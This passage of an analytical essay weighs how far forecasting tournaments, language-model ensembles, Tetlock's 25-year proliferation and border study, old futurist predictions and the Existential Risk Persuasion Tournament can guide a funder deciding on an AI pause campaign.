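Some questions about the pause campaign could meet all of these conditions, such as whether a particular legislature will vote on a pause bill by next June. The funder would learn something from a good forecast of that vote. But the decision also depends on whether a treaty eventually exists and on what the money contributes to it, and the funder can influence both. The tournament did include some conditional questions, in which forecasters predicted an outcome under each of two possible circumstances, but they were still predicting what would happen, not judging what they should do.

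The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, and had to attempt only 25 a year to be paid. The researchers corrected for this by comparing scores within each question, but the funder, unlike the volunteers, can't skip a baffling question.

### Ensembles of language models

Since 2024, researchers have been able to repeat this test with language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Many researchers use ForecastBench, which collects unresolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and datasets, and scores the answers as the outcomes become known.

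*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast separately. Another copy then looks for points on which they disagree, runs further searches and gives a combined forecast. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 (on the 0 to 1 scale) and the median superforecaster had 0.111, a difference too small to be meaningful. On a harder set, based on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, the system did worse than the market prices, scoring 0.126 against 0.111, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave a better result than the prices alone.

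Alur and colleagues also found that a plain mean of the forecasts was hard to beat. When they simply asked a model to read all the forecasts, judge their merits and produce a final number, it did substantially worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. This fits Karnofsky's advice to keep any one perspective from dominating. It also suggests that weighing perspectives by judgment, as a cluster thinker does, can be worse than weighing them equally, although people may not make the same mistakes as models.

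In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that fitted weights did better than equal ones for combining pairs of language models. They compared each of 1,121 pairs with a third model that was stronger than either member. The pair matched or beat the stronger model in 28% of cases with weights fitted to past questions and in 6% with equal weights. The equal-weight mean still did at least as well as both of its members in 66% of cases. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one weighted pair matched or beat the strongest model in the group, but the best pair was identified after scoring, so someone picking a pair in advance should expect less. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model made little difference.

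Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on a random half of the settled questions, so the other half came from the same sources and period. This split is a fair way to test whether weights help when future questions resemble past ones, but that resemblance is in doubt for AI strategy. Research they review also finds that the strongest models' forecasts are highly correlated with each other, and that more accurate models agree more with human crowds. A funder who adds ten language models to a human panel may therefore get much less than ten independent opinions.

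This work adds far more to the number of questions than to their range. Peng and colleagues' data cover 8,556 questions, against about 600 in the IARPA tournament, but the earliest forecasts date from July 2024 and the last questions settled in September 2026, so no horizon exceeds 26 months. The questions that Alur and colleagues scored all settled between July 2024 and June 2025. They complain that ForecastBench includes questions about the ratings of chess players, which have no bearing on policy. But ForecastBench also asked whether people would blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025. Researchers could collect many questions like that one and score them separately to test whether ensembles keep their advantage on unfamiliar subjects, at least over short horizons.

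*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field but includes only systems that make predictions that can later be checked and scored. It leaves out research that estimates the effects of past events. These limits are sensible for a survey of forecasting, but they exclude the quantity the funder most wants to know. Xu and colleagues also note that M6, a recent forecasting competition, highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. Even in finance, where feedback is quick and people agree on what counts as a good result, better forecasts don't automatically lead to better choices.

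### How widely the skill carried over

The best argument for transfer is that the same people did well on very different subjects. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to leadership changes in Zimbabwe, and most forecasters can't have been specialists in more than a few of them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants from the first two years, found forecasting skill surprisingly consistent over time. People who were accurate on one kind of question also tended to be accurate on others, whether the questions were sorted by region, format or how long they stayed open. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

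Specialist knowledge also mattered less than one might expect. Kokotajlo quotes an estimate that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25 to 30%. He thinks the practices that worked look like general truth-finding skills, not specific to geopolitics. If he is right, a funder has some reason to prefer advisers with good forecasting records, even if those records don't include AI. But Alur and colleagues write that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others.

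Using comparison classes, one of the skills, is harder on unfamiliar subjects. When forecasters in the project labelled the principles behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo suspects this may be partly because questions with a good comparison class are easier to begin with. People disagree about which class fits the pause campaign. A superforecaster also told Kokotajlo that continuing trends, such as falling hardware prices, are fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies is very difficult to predict.

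Across the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so their advantage didn't vanish within the first year. But the finding that skill carries over from short questions to long ones comes from two years of data in which the longest question stayed open for 418 days. A question about whether a pause treaty will exist in 2040 has a horizon more than eleven times as long.

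## How accuracy changes over five, ten and twenty-five years

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. They added that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's first project had declined towards chance by five years. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy, checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that description. Most of the "long-term" forecasts in those figures also covered only three to five years. But some of Tetlock's experts had also made forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 researchers could score those too.

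### Bombs and borders

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or Russia's border with Ukraine moving.

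People counted as proliferation experts if they had worked on or written about nuclear weapons. The first group had 4 and the second had 11. Nine of the 1997 group counted as border experts. The rest were highly educated generalists.

The researchers wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they left out countries like Iceland. Three of the candidates declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Because the 1988 and 1997 lists overlapped, these three countries account for 5 of the 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Of the 40 possible border changes, 9 happened, or 23%.

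These are Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The benchmark is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate for that topic and horizon.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Benchmark | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
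| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts did no better than anyone else, with 0.097 against 0.092.

The proliferation experts did better than non-experts mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to the ones that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. This went against the researchers' suspicion that specialists would exaggerate the danger to make their own field look important.

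Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that expertise helped with forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not border changes because the science behind nuclear weapons is much better defined than the science of what makes borders move. They think the answers to a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether alliances could calm its fears, might be enough to reproduce most of the proliferation experts' forecasts. A funder thinking about a pause treaty should ask whether specialists in AI policy have a similar list of questions. If they don't, the border results are probably the better guide to how much their expertise helps.

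Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast on questions about borders as on questions about proliferation. Each extra year added about 0.005 to the Brier score on borders and 0.002 on proliferation. But horizon and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores on either topic.

Error can grow over longer periods without any loss of skill, because events have more time to happen. Even someone who knew the exact base rates would have scored worse at 25 years than at 5, so it is fairer to compare forecasters with that benchmark. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the benchmark's at 5 and 10 years, and about an eighth lower at 25. Proliferation experts' error was about two thirds lower at 10 years and about half lower at 25. (Only one of the 42 proliferation questions had resolved yes at 5 years, so that row shows very little.) The benchmark was hard to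 beat, since nobody in 1997 could have known the base rates for the next 25 years. Forecasters lost skill over longer periods, and on borders they lost most of it, but they still beat the base rates at 25 years.

### Averaging at long range

To test ensembles, the researchers then drew 500 random groups of each size for each topic and horizon, combined each group's forecasts and scored the results. Larger groups usually did better, with diminishing returns. Large enough groups beat both the average member and the base-rate benchmark on both topics at all three horizons.

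The convexity of the Brier score guarantees that the mean forecast beats the average member, but not that it beats the base rate. That it also beat the base rate is therefore an empirical finding. This is also some of the most direct evidence that the gain from aggregation persists over long horizons, which was the second of the funder's five steps.

Aggregation gave its largest benefit at 25 years. The size of the benefit depends on how much people disagree, and forecasts spread out as the horizon grew. For countries that stayed non-nuclear, the standard deviation of non-experts' forecasts rose from 0.12 at 5 years to 0.20 at 25, though some of that spread is between countries rather than between people. If individual forecasts become noisier at longer horizons, averaging can remove more noise, so it can help more even as the ensemble itself becomes less accurate.

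Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more complex method, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator. It starts from the base rate and uses how far each forecaster has moved from it to estimate how much separate information the forecasters hold. With enough forecasts, this method did best at 5 and 10 years, but at 25 years the simple average did slightly better. The researchers suggest that people have specialised knowledge about the next decade, which a method like this can combine, but that their disagreements about later years are largely noise.

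If anything, the comparison favoured the complex method, because the researchers gave it the same base rates they used for the benchmark, which were known only in hindsight. It still performed worse at 25 years. A funder with a panel's forecasts for 2050 therefore has little reason to use anything more complex than the mean, and even less reason to extremize it.

Both methods also beat most of the individual forecasters at every horizon, and the share they beat tended to be larger at longer horizons. This matters to someone who can't tell in advance which forecaster to trust.

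### How much 47 people can show

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The long-range questions were a minor part of a larger project, and few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Of all the answers, 65% were zero.

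The study's biggest weakness is its choice of questions. The researchers deliberately picked things that change slowly, to give forecasters what they call a "sporting chance", and the period was fairly calm. They acknowledge that these choices favored the forecasters. The results therefore show that some long-range forecasting is possible, but not how common questions are that can be forecast so far ahead.

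There were also few events. Three countries account for all the proliferation. All nine border changes were in north-east Africa, the former Soviet Union or the former Yugoslavia, so someone who guessed right about the Soviet collapse could have forecast several of them correctly.

The proliferation experts' advantage doesn't seem to come only from reading the news and ruling out easy cases such as Brazil and Sweden, because they still did better when the researchers looked only at hard cases. One test counted only the countries that went nuclear as hard, which is weak evidence on its own because it favours anyone who gives high probabilities. But the experts also did better when the hard cases included Iran, Iraq and Libya, which never declared that they had a bomb.

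The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have been smaller but still there.

The use of a nuclear weapon in combat, however, would have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance of this happening. Proliferation experts said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. It didn't happen, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If it had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, and the experts would also have done worse on the log score.

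This had to be so, because whoever gives an event the lower probability does worse if it happens. A forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions and a low estimate for a catastrophe can therefore seem to have superior judgment as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen. A funder choosing between AI forecasters may face this problem. The record didn't help at very long range either, because experts and non-experts gave almost the same estimates. Experts put the risk of nuclear war at 29% over the next 50 years and 40% over the next century, and non-experts put it at 30% and 42%.

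### Why the kind of question matters

Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the Good Judgment Project's unpublished final report to IARPA. The chart covers the last three of the project's four years and shows discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters were close to chance, while superforecasters were well above it. The superforecasters also did about as well at 375 days as at 125.

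Muehlhauser thinks the chart's flat line is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year, though he says nobody can know. But a question that opened three months before it closed has no forecasts at 375 days, so the longest-range results come from different and probably fewer questions than the shortest-range ones. The line could be flat because superforecasters predict well that far ahead, or because the long questions happened to be easier.

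Data from public forecasting sites show how badly this can mislead. For Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyist site dating from 2008. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 for more than five. Lower scores are better, so taken at face value, these averages suggest that PredictionBook users predict the distant future more accurately than the near future.

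Almost nobody believes that. Dillon checked whether more experienced users had made the long-range predictions, and found no difference big enough to explain it. The likely explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group reverses when someone pools the groups. Suppose a site has easy and hard questions, with these scores:

| | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
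| Easy questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Forecasts get worse with distance on both easy and hard questions. But if 80% of the one-year forecasts are on hard questions and 80% of the five-year forecasts are on easy ones, the averages are 0.17 at one year and 0.13 at five. This could easily happen in practice because, as niplav points out in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, people like to ask long-range questions about population or the climate, which scientists model fairly well, and short-range ones about markets and elections.

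Comparing forecasts of the same question made on different dates gives a better measure of how accuracy changes with horizon. When niplav did this, forecasts on both PredictionBook and Metaculus became more accurate as the resolution date approached. When niplav instead pooled all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and error was about −0.02 on PredictionBook and +0.02 on Metaculus. Interpreting the slope of a pooled chart of accuracy against horizon therefore requires knowing what the questions were.

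Even comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question can mislead. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and these become easier as the date approaches even if nobody learns anything about the future. If an event has a steady 30% chance of happening in a year, the right forecast at the start of the year is 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. With a month left, either the event has happened and everyone knows it, or the right forecast is about 3%. The expected score is then about 0.02, although the forecaster is no better at predicting what will happen on each coming day. A cleaner test would keep the window fixed, for example by asking every year until 2035 whether some government will endorse a pause during 2036.

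niplav fitted curves to forecasting data to try to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. For PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days at most. Fitting the first type to each question separately gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years, because some of the fitted curves were almost flat. The data aren't enough to determine the answer, because the longest forecasts spanned about ten years on PredictionBook and four on Metaculus.

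Dillon found one pattern that a funder might use. On both sites, things happened less often than people predicted, and the gap seemed to grow for longer-range forecasts. His rough correction, fitted to the PredictionBook data, lowers a 50% forecast to 45% for events less than a year away and to 32% for events more than five years away. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously. His tentative explanation is that most questions have the form "will X happen?", and people hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

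"Will governments sign a treaty to pause AI by 2040?" is that kind of question. If everyone on a panel hesitates in the same way, averaging their forecasts won't correct it, and the crowd median behind the Metaculus figures in Dillon's data had the same fault. But a funder shouldn't cut every long-range forecast by a third, because in the 25-year study, forecasts at the longest horizon were about 6 points too high for proliferation and about 3 points too low for borders.

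Long-range forecasting records also contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. As Dillon notes, the pandemic probably affected many predictions from 2015 on all sorts of subjects. Someone could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts about AI now and find in 2036 that one or two developments had determined how most of them turned out.

### Old predictions about technology

Researchers have also checked old predictions, which avoids waiting decades for results. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to predictions such as the pervasive use of computers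 in business, and its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. Putting 90% on every item would have given them a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. He also considers a kinder reading, that they only thought each innovation had a good chance, but their second list of "less likely" innovations is evidence against it. The odds they gave for that list imply chances of up to 83%, so they must have been surer than that about the first list.

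Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was more favourable to the futurists he studied, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They made many fairly detailed predictions, often for more than 50 years ahead. By his count, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein closer to 35%. Asimov particularly impressed him because the correct predictions didn't seem obvious.

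Muehlhauser counted Kahn and Wiener's hit rate as a failure, while Karnofsky counted roughly the same rate as a success for Asimov. These judgments are less inconsistent than they look, because Muehlhauser was asking about calibration and Karnofsky was asking something closer to whether the predictions contained any information. Getting half right is impressive if most of the predictions were long shots. But we can't tell from the hit rate whether they were, and nobody at the time had other informed people put probabilities on the same statements.

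Dan Luu disagrees with Karnofsky. For *Futurist predictions*, Luu took people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid hand-picking them, and tried to work out which prediction methods had succeeded. According to the summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu considers the overall record quite bad and counts it against current attempts to predict the far future. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, disputes how Luu evaluates track records. The disagreement is hard to settle because the old predictions came without probabilities and scoring them takes a lot of judgment.

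Karnofsky thinks it is in many ways unfair to compare these writers with people who forecast AI today, because the older predictions involved much less work and less weighing of competing arguments. That is reasonable for Asimov but less convincing for Kahn and Wiener, whose book drew on five years of research at their institute.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why he learned so little from records of past long-range forecasts, even after paying for a new study of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" meant. Others are precise but hard to check. When researchers tried to score a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one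 of which counted only people 15 or older.

The forecasts he could have checked rarely came with probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison. Forecasters often had little reason to care about accuracy, since even the best-known exercises he saw seem never to have included a check of the results. If one method did better than another, it was usually impossible to say why, because nobody had run an experiment. The study he paid for treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

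Muehlhauser's last reason is that even Tetlock's data, which avoid most of these problems, may not be a good guide to the forecasts people make when deciding on grants. He writes that most forecasts at Open Philanthropy were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant were close to impossible to state precisely, or would have taken too much work. Staff wrote the forecasts quickly and rarely had a clear base rate. On the other hand, many staff had some training in calibration, which Tetlock's experts probably lacked. He decided that the organisation should keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it would eventually have a record of its own.

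A funder of the pause campaign could do the same, and it would cost very little. It wouldn't help with this year's decision, though.

### Calendar time and the pace of change

Longer forecasts are harder mainly because more happens in the time they cover. In the 25-year study, about 13% of the border questions had resolved yes after 10 years, and about 12% of the proliferation questions after 25. Non-experts scored 0.07 on the border questions and 0.08 on the proliferation questions, so 10 years of border disputes were about as hard for them to forecast as 25 years of nuclear proliferation. This is what we would expect if difficulty depended on the amount of change rather than the length of time. However, each set had only five positive outcomes, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

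If AI changes faster than either, then forecasting AI two or three years ahead might be as hard as forecasting the bomb 25 years ahead. Nobody knows how many years of change in the bomb correspond to one year of change in AI, and the ratio probably differs from question to question. The funder's decision depends both on what AI systems can do, which may change a lot in two years, and on how many months a legislature needs to ratify a treaty, which may hardly change at all.

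The pace may also change along the way, which creates a problem even for careful forecasters. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 19% chance of happening within 10 years and a 41% chance within 25. Tetlock and colleagues used this calculation to check whether people's forecasts for different horizons were consistent. Most people who gave an event some chance within five years raised their estimates too little for the longer horizons. Proliferation experts' forecasts were the most consistent and also the most accurate.

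The formula works only if the risk stays constant. Suppose the chance of a pause treaty is 10% in the first five years, 20% in the next five and 40% in the five after that, perhaps because AI incidents become more frequent. The chance of a treaty within 15 years is then 57%, but a forecaster who compounded the original 10% would say 27%. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to decay faster when base rates are volatile. They also suggest that the best forecasters might then lose the most accuracy, because their forecasts follow the constant-risk formula most closely. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that the best forecasters in stable periods will also be the best in periods of rapid change.

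Extending the curves raises the same worry. From the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years, the researchers projected that border forecasters would do no better than a constant forecast of 50% after a little more than 50 years, and that proliferation experts would still beat it after a century. But a constant 50% is easy to beat on rare events. Forecasting 0% for every country would have scored 0.12 on proliferation at 25 years, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. The projection also depends on the world continuing to change at the rate it did between 1988 and 2022, which is one of the main points of disagreement about AI.

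Accuracy seemed to decline more slowly among forecasters who did well early on. The proliferation experts were ahead at 5 years and still ahead at 25, while the border experts had no advantage at any point. Two topics provide only a hint, but before paying for a specialist's view of 2040, the funder could check whether AI policy specialists beat generalists on questions that resolve within a year or two. If they don't, there is little reason to expect them to do better at fifteen years. Measuring how accuracy declines for AI forecasts would require long-range questions about AI, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, and a long wait for the answers.

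Dillon mentions another way round the problem: forecasting nearer milestones and extrapolating from them. The funder could ask whether a particular legislature will vote on a pause bill next year, instead of asking about a treaty in 2040. This keeps the panel at horizons where forecasters have a good record. But someone still has to decide how much a vote next year should change the estimated chance of a treaty in 2040, and no tournament has scored that kind of judgment about AI.

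## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They included superforecasters and experts on these risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some questions settled within three years, and others concern the year 2100. Because the same people answered both kinds, researchers can check whether those who did well on the short-term questions gave different forecasts for 2100.

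Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and near-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT added debate, and the plan, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was for experts to contribute knowledge, superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups to converge on good forecasts.

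### Who took part and what they did

Accounts of the tournament differ on how many participants were experts and how many were superforecasters. The original report counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, but one of the institute's later summaries reverses these numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the forecasts as the gold standard for estimating biological risks, gives 170 participants, half experts and half superforecasters.

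Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Another 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers recruited experts by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The experts therefore don't represent their fields, as the organisers acknowledge.

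The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they discussed the questions and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the fourth, the merged teams looked at another team's arguments. Participants gave individual forecasts throughout and could change them until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

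The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 by a later count that presumably treats each date and sub-question separately. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Paying forecasters for accuracy is simple when a question resolves soon, but for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for the truth, their best guess at the truth is the natural answer to give.

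In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give an example of how the method could go wrong. Three people estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three people choose it, because anyone who changed their answer would lose the prize. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

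They also give a mathematical model. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate is *t*, and she expects the average of the other forecasts to be *a*. She gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, so she chooses the forecast *f* that minimises

α(f − t)² + π(f − a)²

Her best choice is (αt + πa)/(α + π), a weighted average of her own estimate, t, and the average she expects from the others, a. If she has no reason to think the others are biased in one direction, she expects their average to equal her own estimate, and she reports it honestly. But if she thinks they are all too high, she moves her answer towards theirs. With π three times as large as α, she moves three quarters of the way. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect such a bias in a panel of people with strong track records. But whether people with strong track records are biased about AI risk is one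 of the things in dispute.

A bias that nobody suspects is worse, because forecasters who are all wrong by the same amount still predict each other perfectly and earn the full reward.

To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly split participants into three groups and told one that prizes would depend on Brier scores, another that prizes would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring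 but better than the lottery.

This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as scoring against the facts. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the facts, so everyone else was predicting forecasts that were tied to reality. In the XPT, participants were predicting the forecasts of people who couldn't be scored against the facts on extinction by 2100 either. Participants also gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would say, and the reciprocal score was based on the predictions. This removed the incentive to move their own forecasts towards the crowd's, but it also weakened the financial reason to think hard about those forecasts.

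### What the two groups predicted

Superforecasters' median estimates were a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by then. AI experts' median estimates were 3% and 12%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The teams' written arguments help explain why forecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe. Many thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone, since an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara. Those with low estimates also argued that AI would need further breakthroughs, and that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. Those with high estimates cited the speed of recent progress, engineered pathogens, and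 the possibility that people would get only a few chances to make a powerful system safe. The two sides disagreed partly because they used different reference classes, with one counting AI among technologies that enthusiasts had overrated for decades and the other extrapolating from the last ten years.

The groups disagreed about nuclear war almost as much as about AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the ratio was eight. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from a general attitude to catastrophe, and that a funder can't resolve that part by learning more about AI.

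Opinions varied a lot within the groups too. One participant reports putting extinction from AI at 22%, and another had a teammate who said humanity couldn't end unless God decided to end it. The medians also depended on who was counted. The 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction, so leaving out the roughly a dozen who didn't answer lowered the figure by two fifths.

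Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores on this skill, called reciprocal scores, gave AI extinction by 2100 a median of about 0.09%. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put AI catastrophe at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. These scores may not be a good reason to trust their forecasts more, however. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have already known each other's views.

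The way the questions were asked may have influenced the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. The two versions also came with different examples of familiar probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference. An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less susceptible to this, which seems likely. But the public's two medians differed by a factor of nearly a million, so a much smaller effect could still matter.

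The XPT participants also had background notes listing seven earlier estimates or surveys of AI risk, four of which gave exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many people had treated the highest published estimates as the alarmist position and hadn't wanted to go beyond them. If so, the forecasts were less independent than they looked, and averaging them would not have removed the error this caused.

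The groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. But superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put nuclear risk first when asked how they would allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. A funder choosing between causes could still have got similar advice from two groups whose probabilities differed eightfold. Their answers are less useful for deciding about the pause campaign, because someone can think AI deserves more money but expect the campaign to backfire.

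### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't soon be proved wrong. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

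That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits one less critical of the forecasters. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several more decades of progress would also make unusual forecasts about 2100 and ordinary ones about 2024. Overestimating other people's worry doesn't show that a forecaster is wrong about AI.

Participants blame the format for much of the failure. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months and many had run out of energy. One commenter on the results noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants discussed the questions in comment threads, and one wished they had held calls to explore their disagreements. One superforecaster thought that two weeks of discussion had achieved most of what three months did, and that the organisers had spread people over too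 many questions.

That superforecaster's main success was with someone who doubted that an AI system could ever understand causation. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, which made the problem look more solvable. He thought the person probably had similar doubts that they never described.

Some participants were also unimpressed by the quality of the debate. They remember people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one person predicting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another participant believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, although he wasn't one. These are a few people's memories, posted online after the results came out, and the medians would have limited the effect of a few absurd answers. But if low effort was common, the XPT is weaker evidence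 of what careful debate can achieve.

In the survey after the tournament, respondents answered questions about extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely. Respondents also answered questions about a scenario in which world output grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
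|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, given the growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Extinction by 2200, given the growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

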